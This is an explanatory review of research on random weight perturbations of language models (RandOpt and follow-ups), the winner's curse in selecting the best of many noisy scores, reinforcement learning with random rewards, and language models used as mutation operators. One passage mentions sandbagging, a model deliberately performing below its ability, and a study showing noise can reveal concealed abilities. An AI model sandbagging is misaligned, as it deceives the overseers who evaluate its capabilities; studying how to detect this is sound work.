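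The perturbations were blind throughout, but blind noise in weight space can have favourable effects because earlier training determines what small changes do. In the network trained on many shapes, a small random change to the weights often switched it between patterns it had already learned. Similarly, the bacteria's share of beneficial mutations depended on which mutations past selection had already used up.

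Gan and Isola compare this to the Baldwin effect, in which evolution favours organisms that can adapt quickly by learning during their lifetimes. They don't know what creates the effect in language models. The signal experiment suggests that varied training data matters, but it doesn't show that variety is the cause in a network thousands of times larger.

### RandOpt

Gan and Isola exploit these perturbations with a procedure they call RandOpt. It makes 5,000 perturbed copies of a model, scores each on 200 training questions and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer.

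They compared RandOpt with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies at equal training compute. The evolution strategies run, for example, used 30 offspring for 167 steps, also about 5,000 evaluations. The table shows test accuracy for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

| Task | Original | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0% | 32.6% | 55.6% | 58.4% |
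| GSM8K | 79.8% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 58.6% | 64.6% | 61.9% | 68.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 69.5% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 75.9% |
| ROCStories (story ordering) | 54.7% | 56.3% | 64.5% | 56.5% |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 38.5% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 42.3% |

RandOpt did best on mathematics and fell behind evolution strategies on the other three tasks. It can be very fast because the copies don't depend on one another. A run with 2,000 guesses spread over 200 processors took 3.2 minutes.

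But the comparison includes only training compute. To answer each question, RandOpt runs 50 models, while the other methods in the table run one. When Gan and Isola also gave evolution strategies a 50-way vote, they beat RandOpt on GSM8K for all six models tested. Keeping only the best perturbation was much less effective than voting. Training one model on the 50 models' answers recovered most of the benefit, reaching 84.3% on GSM8K with the 3-billion-parameter model.

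RandOpt failed on networks without pretraining and on GPT-2, an early language model with about 100 million parameters. Gan and Isola present RandOpt mainly as a probe, and take its success to mean that adapting a model is easy once pretraining has been thorough enough. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) considers a guided search for one good model, which would avoid the extra computation of voting. Bayesian optimisation chooses later guesses using earlier scores as well as the original weights, so those guesses are not blind.

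### How much of the gain is formatting?

A model can lose marks on GSM8K by putting a correct answer in the wrong place, so Gan and Isola sorted RandOpt's results on 1,319 test questions by what had changed from the original model. The ensemble got 86.7% of all questions right, including 19.0% that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly and 12.3% that it had answered incorrectly. Another 0.7% went from right to wrong.

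About three-fifths of the newly correct answers therefore came from formatting. These figures imply that the original model scored only about 56% in this test, compared with 79.8% in the main results, so the marking was presumably stricter here. Formatting may account for a smaller share of the gain in the main results. It also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gain.

Another possible explanation for RandOpt's results is that noise undoes sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. Tice and colleagues found in 2025 that adding noise can reveal abilities that sandbagging models conceal. Gan and Isola doubt that this explains their results, because RandOpt also improved OLMo 3, whose training data and methods are public and include no deliberate sandbagging.

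### Random biases on a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but questioned whether they depend on experts in weight space. Perturbing a single component in the first layer of OLMo 3 7B recovered at least 85% of RandOpt's gain on Countdown.

Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the model's logits. A logit is the number a language model gives each token in its vocabulary at each step, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. For each variant, they drew one random number per token and added it to that token's logit at every step and on every question. This made the model slightly more likely to use some tokens and less likely to use others. As in RandOpt, they scored many variants on 200 questions, kept the best 50 and combined their answers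 by vote.

These output biases matched or exceeded weight perturbations on most reasoning tasks. With 1,000 guesses for each method, they raised OLMo 3 7B from 63.3% to 81.3% on MATH-500, while weight perturbations reached 74.7%. Some of these differences could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison, with 5,000 guesses and the original code and data, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Output biases were better on three, all reasoning tasks, and worse on three, all in story ordering or chemistry.

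The table shows some results from the stricter comparison. In the last column, the unmodified model answers each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling, and the most common answer is used as its final answer.

| Model and task | Original | Weight perturbations | Output biases | Ordinary sampling with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
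| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 13.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B, USPTO | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

For the larger models, voting alone explains most of the gain. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers, a vote among 50 samples is almost always right. Selection matters more for weaker models, whose most common answer is often wrong.

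Gan and Isola report that the baseline, ordinary sampling with a vote, scores 66.8% on Countdown with OLMo 3 7B, while Dufour and colleagues report 92.0%. RandOpt has a clear advantage over the first figure but none over the second.

Dufour and colleagues argue that small weight perturbations work mainly by shifting the logits. At σ = 0.001, a linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred token. At σ = 0.004 it predicted only 47.2%, so the argument is much weaker for the noise that Gan and Isola used to measure density. The language experiments also only cover models with up to 7 billion parameters. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure in weight space.

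Their result changes the explanation of RandOpt but is consistent with the idea that blind noise can help. The output biases are also blind, and they help because pretraining has already made good answers likely enough for a small bias to produce them.

### A held-out check across 18 models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the search for individual experts on 18 models. For each model, they drew 300 perturbations at each of several noise sizes adjusted to that model. They scored every perturbed copy on 32 questions, then scored the best 20 on 64 new questions. To count as an expert, a copy had to write fluently and beat the original model by at least 10 percentage points on the new questions.

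On GSM8K, 20% of the re-scored copies were experts on average, but the share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, 12% for Qwen3.6-27B and at most 3% for ten of the models. Experts of this strength are therefore not common around every large pretrained model. This doesn't directly contradict the rise in expert density with model size, because a strong model has less room to gain 10 points.

Experts were much rarer for nine other behaviours, including answering in French, writing like a pirate and returning the last word of the input. Only 1.3% of the re-scored copies for these behaviours were experts.

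Gröger and colleagues explain the difference by the width of the region that produces a behaviour. They trained one constant vector per layer and added it to the model's internal activations on every input. Across 17 tasks, this worked as well as a standard fine-tuning method with far more trainable parameters, which suggests that the models already had most of the abilities they needed. They then rescaled and rotated the vectors to measure how far each could change before it lost half its effect.

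Random search found no experts for the quarter of model–behaviour pairs with the narrowest regions, and found experts for 17% of the pairs in the quarter with the widest. French, pirate speech and a grumpy persona had the narrowest regions, and random search found no expert for any of them in any model. A model can therefore have an ability that is easy to train but almost impossible to find by randomly perturbing its weights.

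### Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

A candidate's measured score is its true accuracy plus an error that depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Choosing the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors, an effect known as the winner's curse, so this check needs held-out questions.

If 5,000 candidates all have a true accuracy of 50% and each answers 200 questions with independent errors, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.54 percentage points. The highest of 5,000 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.68 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears about 13 points (3.68 × 3.54) better than it is. The best 50 appear about 9.4 points better than they are, on average. Picking the best of 10,000 training seeds inflates measured accuracy in the same way.

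Testing more candidates inflates the best score further, though slowly. The best of 10 would score about 5.4 points too high. Testing each candidate on more questions reduces this error, and with 2,000 questions each, the best of 5,000 would score only about 4.1 points too high.

Real candidates also differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement, when the selection questions are fresh, as

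(1 − h²) σₛ κ,

where σₛ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal numbers. Breeders use the same h² to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. If true accuracies in the example have a standard deviation of 1 point, h² is about 0.07. The winner's score is then about 13.5 points above average, but its true accuracy is only about 1 point above.

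In RandOpt, the errors aren't independent, because all the copies answer the same questions and share most of their behaviour. A lucky set of questions raises every score and doesn't affect the ranking. The inflation in the winner's lead over the other copies can therefore be less than 13 points, but it is still considerable. Dufour and colleagues found that the best single perturbation of OLMo 3 7B gained 11 points on the Countdown questions used for selection and only 2.4 points on held-out ones.

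Selection seems to have added very little in that experiment. On 200 held-out questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, unselected copies 69.4% and the original model 67.7%. Noise alone apparently raised accuracy slightly, which the curvature term allows when a model sits in a dip in accuracy. But a 1.7-point gain on 200 questions is small and could be due to the choice of questions.

Testing the winner on new questions gives a fair estimate of its accuracy, as long as nobody uses the new scores to choose again. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař compared ordinary perturbations with a search restricted to a few directions, using Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown. When he chose the models before testing them, the restricted search won two of four comparisons and lost the other two. Choosing by the test scores made the results look stronger, but nobody could do that in practice.

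Correcting the winning score reduces its inflation but doesn't necessarily identify the better model, because near-ties remain hard to rank. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies the winner's curse in leaderboards, gives the example of two models with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. If their errors are independent, the worse model has about a 44% chance of scoring higher.

Repeated selection can also accumulate harmful changes. Suppose a change lowers true accuracy by 2 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. About one in six such changes will look like an improvement. The accepted changes will appear to raise accuracy by about 1 point on average, although each lowers it by 2.

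### When the score is a proxy

Testing on new questions removes the effect of lucky errors, but it can't reveal a difference between the score and the intended goal. A tendency to use the right format or to favour a common answer will raise the score on new questions just as it did on the old ones.

Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its ability at the intended task, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and an unrelated habit that the scoring rewards, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Even with no measurement error, the best of 5,000 candidates scores about 11.6 points above average, and it would keep that lead on a held-out test scored the same way. Only about 1.2 of those points come from ability, and the other 10.5 come from the habit.

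If the habit also damages the intended goal, the winner can be worse than an average candidate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a related result for choosing treatments with a predictive model. In its example, the model is accurate on past data and passes a test on separate data. The treatment it recommends still has no benefit, because choosing the best prediction leads to the cases where the model is wrong.

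Gan and Isola define a task expert as any model that does well on the benchmark. If blue pictures score well, random search around an image generator's weights will find "blue thickets", regions whose models tend to produce bluish images.

The chemistry task is a less artificial case. It asks for the class of a chemical reaction, and a program that always names the most common class would score 31.9%. In the stricter comparison by Dufour and colleagues, weight perturbations and output biases each raised Qwen2.5-3B's test accuracy from 7.0% to exactly 31.9%. Judged by accuracy alone, this is a gain of nearly 25 points that carries over to new data.

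With OLMo 3 7B and 1,000 guesses, output biases had higher accuracy on this task than weight perturbations (42.7% against 39.4%), but they achieved it by naming the most common class more often. When Dufour and colleagues gave every reaction class equal weight, weight perturbations scored higher, at 29.7% against 26.7%.

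## Reinforcement learning with random rewards

Random changes to a pretrained model's weights can bring out abilities it already has, but in the experiments that showed this, researchers scored the changed copies and kept the best. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a gain without this selection. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, and rewarded each answer according to a simulated coin toss. After 300 steps, its accuracy on the competition problems of MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points, from a starting point of 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

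The coin tosses do not depend on the model's answers, so either something else in the training connects them to accuracy or the gain comes from another source.

### Policy gradients and GRPO

A language model gives each possible answer y to a question x a probability π(y|x). Researchers call this distribution the policy. Policy-gradient training tries to raise the expected reward,

J(θ) = Σ π(y|x) R(y),

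where the sum runs over all answers. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y|x)].

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of answer y fastest. The program samples some answers and moves the parameters along each answer's direction in proportion to that answer's reward. Evolution strategies use a formula with the same form, but they sample weights instead of answers.

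GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same question and converts their rewards to z-scores, as evolution strategies do with the scores of offspring. Researchers call the z-score of answer i its advantage, Aᵢ. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token gets the advantage of its answer. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect.

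### Why random rewards should cancel

When a fair coin decides the reward, the expected reward J is ½ for every setting of the parameters, so its gradient is zero everywhere.

GRPO's normalisation doesn't change this. Take any fixed group of answers and average over the coin tosses. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and the coin treats all the answers alike, so each advantage has the same average, which must be zero. Therefore

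E[Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x)] = Σ E[Aᵢ] ∇log π(yᵢ|x) = 0.

When most answers are correct, random rewards go mostly to correct answers, but so do the penalties, as Shao and colleagues point out. The two effects cancel, so the correctness of most rewarded answers doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Individual updates don't cancel out. If only one answer in a group of 16 gets a reward, its advantage is 3.87, and the model becomes more likely to repeat it, whether it is right or wrong. Over many steps, the parameters follow a random walk. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding answers at random with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points with each. At 0.001, only about one group gets any reward in a step with 64 questions and 16 answers to each. With a probability of zero, nothing changed, as expected from the theory.

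A random walk in a model's parameters with no average movement can still change average accuracy, because accuracy is a curved function of the parameters. Suppose a model has a good and a bad way of answering, and one parameter sets the log-odds of choosing the good one. Adding zero-mean Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to this parameter raises the average probability of the good way from 13.5% to about 24%, since the probability has more room to rise than to fall. The same noise leaves a starting probability of 50% unchanged on average and lowers one of 65% to about 60%. Unbiased noise could therefore help a weak model on average, but in this simple form it can't explain a gain of 21 points from 49.4%.

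### How clipping could favour habits

GRPO usually makes several updates with the same batch of answers. In the original experiment, each batch contained 1,024 answers, and the program used 128 of them for each of eight updates. From the second update on, the current model differs from the one that wrote the answers. GRPO tracks the difference for each token through the ratio

r = π_new(token)/π_old(token),

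and maximises

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

The clip function replaces r with the nearest value in the range if it lies outside. With ε = 0.2, the usual choice in these experiments, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. This prevents large, destabilising updates, but it also biases the effect of random rewards:

1. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up until r passes 1.2, where the gradient becomes zero.
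2. A negative advantage pushes the probability down until r falls below 0.8, where the gradient again becomes zero.
3. Between 0.8 and 1.2, random rewards push up and down equally, so the average push is zero.
4. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones. The average push is then back toward the range.

This pull is not symmetric, because no probability can exceed 1. A token with an old probability of 0.85 has a ceiling of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach. It can only fall below its floor of 0.68, so any average push is upward. The same is true of every token with an old probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.833. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has a ceiling of 0.024, so a rise of 0.4 percentage points can trigger a downward push.

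A rare token also has a floor, at 0.016, where the average push is upward. But it reaches its ceiling slightly sooner, because its log-odds have to rise by only 0.19 to get there, compared with a fall of 0.23 to reach the floor.

Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping concentrates probability on what the model already tends to do. This bias depends on the model's previous probabilities, not on which answers are correct, so it raises accuracy only if the model's usual behaviour is more accurate than the alternatives.

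### When the habit is a good one

Shao and colleagues studied the habit of code reasoning most closely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program as part of its answer and then predicts the output of the program, which it cannot run. The table shows how this habit relates to accuracy on MATH-500 before training. The last column gives the change in accuracy when the researchers, without any training, made each answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python.

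| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change with Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | n/a | 0% of answers used code, so 36.8% overall | −21.6 |

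Random rewards worked best where the habit was useful. The smaller mathematics model improved too, but only after about 100 steps. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. With random rewards, OLMo models' performance stayed about the same, and Llama models improved little or got worse.

During training with random rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers containing code rose from 65% to 95.6%. If answers with code and answers without code had each stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half the actual gain.

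To test whether code reasoning causes the gains, Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing the word "python". A reward for correct formatting then stopped helping. But a reward for matching particular wrong answers still raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before, so code reasoning can't be the only cause. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also reduces repetition.

The low starting point makes these gains easier to achieve. The model is so sensitive to its prompt that even meaningless placeholder text sometimes raised its accuracy before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised evaluations. They argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples.

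### Training without clipping

If clipping causes the gain, the gain should disappear without clipping. Shao and colleagues tested this by either deleting the clipping from the code, enlarging the portion of answers used for each update, or collecting fewer answers per batch. The last two leave only one update per batch, so r is always 1 and clipping never takes effect.

Averaged over several seeds, none of the three setups without clipping improved meaningfully, while runs with clipping improved consistently. The average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed about constant without it.

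But the runs with one update per batch also made only an eighth as many updates, so their parameters had less opportunity to drift randomly. The runs with the clipping deleted made the full number of updates, and their results varied widely. Some reached high accuracy, so clipping isn't necessary for a gain, though it may make one more reliable.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping helps at all. They trained the same model on the same questions, with the same learning rate and clipping range, and repeated each setup several times. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

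They also calculate that the unclipped part of GRPO's objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that the correction can't provide a meaningful learning signal. But this compares typical sizes, and with random rewards the larger part averages to zero. A steady bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, while independent noise grows only with the square root. If the noise were 17 times as large as the bias at each step, the two would have contributed equally after 17², or 289, steps. The calculation doesn't rule out a slow effect, so the training runs are stronger evidence against clipping.

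### Memorised test questions

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that a model saw the test questions during pretraining. Random rewards might then help it recall answers it had memorised.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test question and checked how often they completed the rest word for word. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and LiveMathBench is a set of problems released after the Qwen models.

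| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's score is hard to explain without memorisation, because the missing text usually contains information needed to solve the problem.

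The gains from random rewards follow the same order. Shao and colleagues found that scores improved by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but the gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which postdates all their models. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, so the difference is imprecise.

For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. A typical problem combines fractions, squares and brackets in five or ten steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

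Wu and colleagues go too far when they take this to rule out the explanation that Qwen benefits because it is good at mathematics. Long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333 require different skills from competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

They also found that part of the apparent gain comes from the prompt format. The chat template, which marks up a conversation for the model, lowers the untrained model's accuracy considerably, so much of the improvement during training only brings the model back to the accuracy it has without the template.

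Contamination and clipping could both be part of the same explanation. Contamination would explain why the model tends to recall solutions, and clipping would explain how random rewards strengthen that tendency.

### Entropy and model strength

Chen and colleagues accept that random rewards can help but think that clipping mainly affects entropy, which here measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. During training with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

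Their theory also predicts that, because of curvature, entropy can change without clipping even though the average update is zero. For a choice between two options, random updates lower the expected entropy if the more likely option has a probability below 82.4%. Above that, they raise it, because a model that is already very confident has more room to become less confident than more confident.

However, entropy doesn't determine accuracy, which in these experiments sometimes rose as entropy rose and sometimes as it fell. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder questions from past AIME competitions, accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. They argue that concentrating probability on a model's most likely answers helps when those answers are correct and can harm the model when they are wrong.

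Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to model strength. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. With truthful rewards, the correct answers together receive a credit of n(G − n)/G, before division by the standard deviation. They define the damage from random rewards as the reduction in this credit. The damage has mean n(G − n)/G and variance n(G − n)/(4G). In a group of 16, the expected damage falls from 4 when 8 answers are correct to 1.75 when 14 are.

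The formula may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why they improve. The expected damage equals the whole credit, so correct answers receive no credit on average, however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetric, so a group with 2 correct answers has the same damage as one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that, for a strong model, a smaller share of the damage comes from groups in which mistaken rewards outnumber mistaken penalties. This smaller share doesn't change the average credit, which is still zero.

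The experiments support a link between a model's strength and its improvement under random rewards. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. It improved by a comparable amount with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains.

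The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination as an explanation for the gains, although Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination can't explain them. They note that both the original Llama model and the stronger model it learned from show contamination on MATH-500. The failure of the smaller Qwen model, which may also be contaminated, shows only that contamination isn't always enough to produce gains.

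### The same answers and the same coin tosses

A model's strength affects both the answers it generates and how it responds to updates. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Probe with Participation Trophies* using two checkpoints from OLMo-2 7B's training. The early checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining, and the late one had trained on another 5 billion tokens of higher-quality and task-focused text.

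Each of the two checkpoints generated a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, keeping the rewards the same for each checkpoint. They repeated each pairing of checkpoint and answer set 16 times, with 500 updates per run, and tested the models on newly generated arithmetic problems.

| Source of answers | Learner | Initial accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
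|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Early | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Early checkpoint | Late | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Late checkpoint | Early | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Late checkpoint | Late | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The late checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. The number of rewarded wrong answers can't explain this, because it was the same for both learners. Both learners also gained more from the late checkpoint's answers.

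The gains varied widely between runs. When the late checkpoint learned from the early one's answers, the best of the 16 runs gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the mean gain of 4.5. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The result is more robust when the late checkpoint learned from its own answers, because the mean gain would still be nearly 12 points without the best run.

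Curvature might explain part of this pattern. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain far more, so a wide random walk could raise its average accuracy without any bias. Mao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't explain why the late checkpoint's accuracy varies so much more.

Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was no correct answer to reward. A later OLMo-2 checkpoint started at 20.5% accuracy. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run when the prompt contained only random tokens. The instruction presumably leads the model to produce mathematical reasoning, which random updates can strengthen.

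Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure reachability, their term for the highest expected performance a model can attain under given limits on its training. They found three stages across OLMo-2's checkpoints. Early checkpoints hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. For checkpoints from the start of the additional training onward, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

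The paper proves that random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. But many of its headline figures are from the best of several runs, and picking the best run uses the correct answers. The paper defines reachability in terms of expected performance, so the mean gain is a better guide to reachability than the maximum.

### What is still in dispute

Researchers agree that the average update is zero in the plain method, but disagree about which departure from that method explains the gains from random rewards. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains to clipping and say that they "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Chen and colleagues reject clipping as the cause. Both groups observed successful runs without clipping, so clipping can't be the only cause.

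Contamination could plausibly explain much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, but not the gains that Mao and colleagues found on new problems. Their results with identical answers and rewards also show that a model's current accuracy can't be the whole explanation. All three factors may contribute, in proportions that vary with the model and the test.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, considers the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models. Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards in 2025, also used a fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate and stopped answers at 1,024 tokens. A decisive test would change only the clipping, use many random seeds, and measure accuracy on problems written after the model's pretraining.

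## Mutation operators that learn, including language models

Evolution strategies that perturb a model's weights with fixed Gaussian noise get their direction only from the scores. Other methods build some direction into the variation itself. CMA-ES learns from earlier successes which changes to try, and newer systems have a language model read the task and propose a change that might help.

### The rule of unbiased mutation

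Hans-Georg Beyer and Hans-Paul Schwefel's 2002 introduction to evolution strategies sets out the classical rule that mutation should explore without using the scores and favour no direction, while selection uses the scores to guide the search. The rule guards against a designer's wrong guesses about where the optimum lies. Beyer and Schwefel recommended Gaussian mutations for real-valued problems because the Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance and so adds the fewest assumptions.

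Per Kristian Lehre and Carsten Witt gave the rule a mathematical form in 2012, for strings of zeros and ones. Their operators make each offspring from one earlier string. The probability of a mutation must stay the same if we flip the same positions in parent and offspring, or reorder the positions of both in the same way. The operators therefore can't favour particular bit values or coordinates (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026, *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*). Lehre and Witt proved that when a single string of n bits is best, any search restricted to such operators needs at least on the order of n log n evaluations to find it.

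Suppose the best string is 100 ones and the search starts with 50 ones and 50 zeros. Flipping one random bit at a time and keeping improvements takes about 450 attempts on average. An operator that always turns a zero into a one is also blind to the objective, but it treats zeros and ones differently. It takes exactly 50 attempts here, and would never produce an improvement if the best string were 100 zeros.

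Unbiased mutation operators can still make candidates worse on average, just as zero-mean noise raises the loss on average near a minimum. For example, if the objective is to maximise the number of ones in a 100-bit string and 90 bits are already ones, flipping a random bit makes the string worse 90% of the time.

### How CMA-ES learns a shape

Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed CMA-ES in the 1990s. Its state includes a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which gives the shape of the mutation distribution. In outline, each generation has five steps:

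1. Draw offspring xᵢ = m + σyᵢ, where yᵢ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C.
2. Rank the offspring by score and keep the better half, with weights wᵢ that add up to one and are larger for better offspring.
3. Move m to the weighted average of the offspring kept.
4. Replace C by (1 − c)C + c Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ, where c is a small learning rate.
5. Raise σ if recent moves of m point the same way, and lower it if they cancel out.

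The full method also adds a term to C based on the recent path of m.

In the valley L = ½(x² + 100y²), let m be (1, 0), σ be 0.1 and C start with variance 1 in every direction. For simplicity, suppose the four offspring lie one step of length σ from m, along −x, +x, −y and +y. Their losses are 0.405, 0.605, 1.0 and 1.0, so CMA-ES keeps the two along x. With equal weights and c = 0.2, the variance along x stays at 1 and the variance along y falls to 0.8. The mean doesn't move, because the two steps cancel, but the next offspring will tend to spread less along y, where steps raise the loss more, than along x.

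On a quadratic loss, C gradually approaches a multiple of the inverse Hessian. In the valley, mutations along y end up a tenth as large as those along x. With standard deviations of 0.1 along x and 0.01 along y, about 48% of mutations at (1, 0) lower the loss, compared with about 14% when both are 0.1.

Given m, σ and C, the mutations still average zero and are still blind. Rotating the valley by 90 degrees, so that x became the steep direction, would not change the distribution of the next generation. At the corresponding point (0, 1), only about 5% of these mutations would lower the loss, fewer than with the round distribution. The learned shape reflects which steps worked on the old objective, and the algorithm can correct it only by using new scores.

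### A language model as the mutation operator

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, evolves computer programs with a loop of this kind:

1. Pick a parent from a stored collection of programs, favouring high scores, along with a few other good programs as examples.
2. Write a prompt containing the task, the parent's code, its score and the examples.
3. Have a language model write a change to the parent.
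4. Run the changed program and score it automatically.
5. Store the result and repeat.

Traditional genetic programming has the same loop, except that the mutation swaps a random part of the program for another random part.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) used an open-source version to search for quantum error-correcting codes. Each program in the search generates codes by choosing exponents for pairs of polynomials. In one early mutation, the language model widened the range of exponents and added a rule favouring those that share no factor with the size of the code's grid. The search's score rose by 22%. A random edit could have widened the range but would almost never have produced the rule.

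The objective influences proposals like this before selection acts. If the task changes from packing boxes into as few containers as possible to spreading them over as many as possible, while the parent stays the same, the prompt changes. This changes the distribution of the model's proposals before the search has scored any offspring. This is directed variation of the kind that Cairns and colleagues looked for in starving bacteria.

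The proposals could still be called blind if the prompt counts as part of the state, as the Gaussian does in CMA-ES. But the prompt describes the objective, so if the objective changed and the prompt did not, the model would have a false description of the task. The Gaussian can stay the same when the objective changes, because information about the objective reaches it only through past scores.

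### Operators as learned proposals

Brandenberger and colleagues call such operators "learned proposal operators". In their general model, an operator takes k earlier candidates and returns a probability distribution over new ones. With k = 0 it generates a candidate from scratch, with k = 1 it mutates one, and with k of 2 or more it combines several. Using an operator takes up part of a budget. Information about the objective comes only from feedback on the candidates the search has produced, and they ask how high the expected best score can be within the budget.

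The cost of language-model mutations matters because classical mutations cost almost nothing, so a genetic algorithm can try millions. Cruz-Benito and colleagues spent about $237 on language-model fees for 1,651 iterations across five campaigns, or roughly 14 cents per iteration.

The simplest result concerns candidates that are single numbers, where the score is the number itself. Generation draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and mutation turns x into

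μx + σZ,

where Z is a standard Gaussian number. What matters is whether μ is below, equal to or above 1. If μ is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, each mutation loses a tenth of the parent's value on average, and 1,000 mutations can't raise the expected best score above about 19. If μ is 1, the best score grows in proportion to the number of mutations and reaches about 200. If μ is 1.1, it grows exponentially, and 100 mutations multiply an early lead by nearly 14,000.

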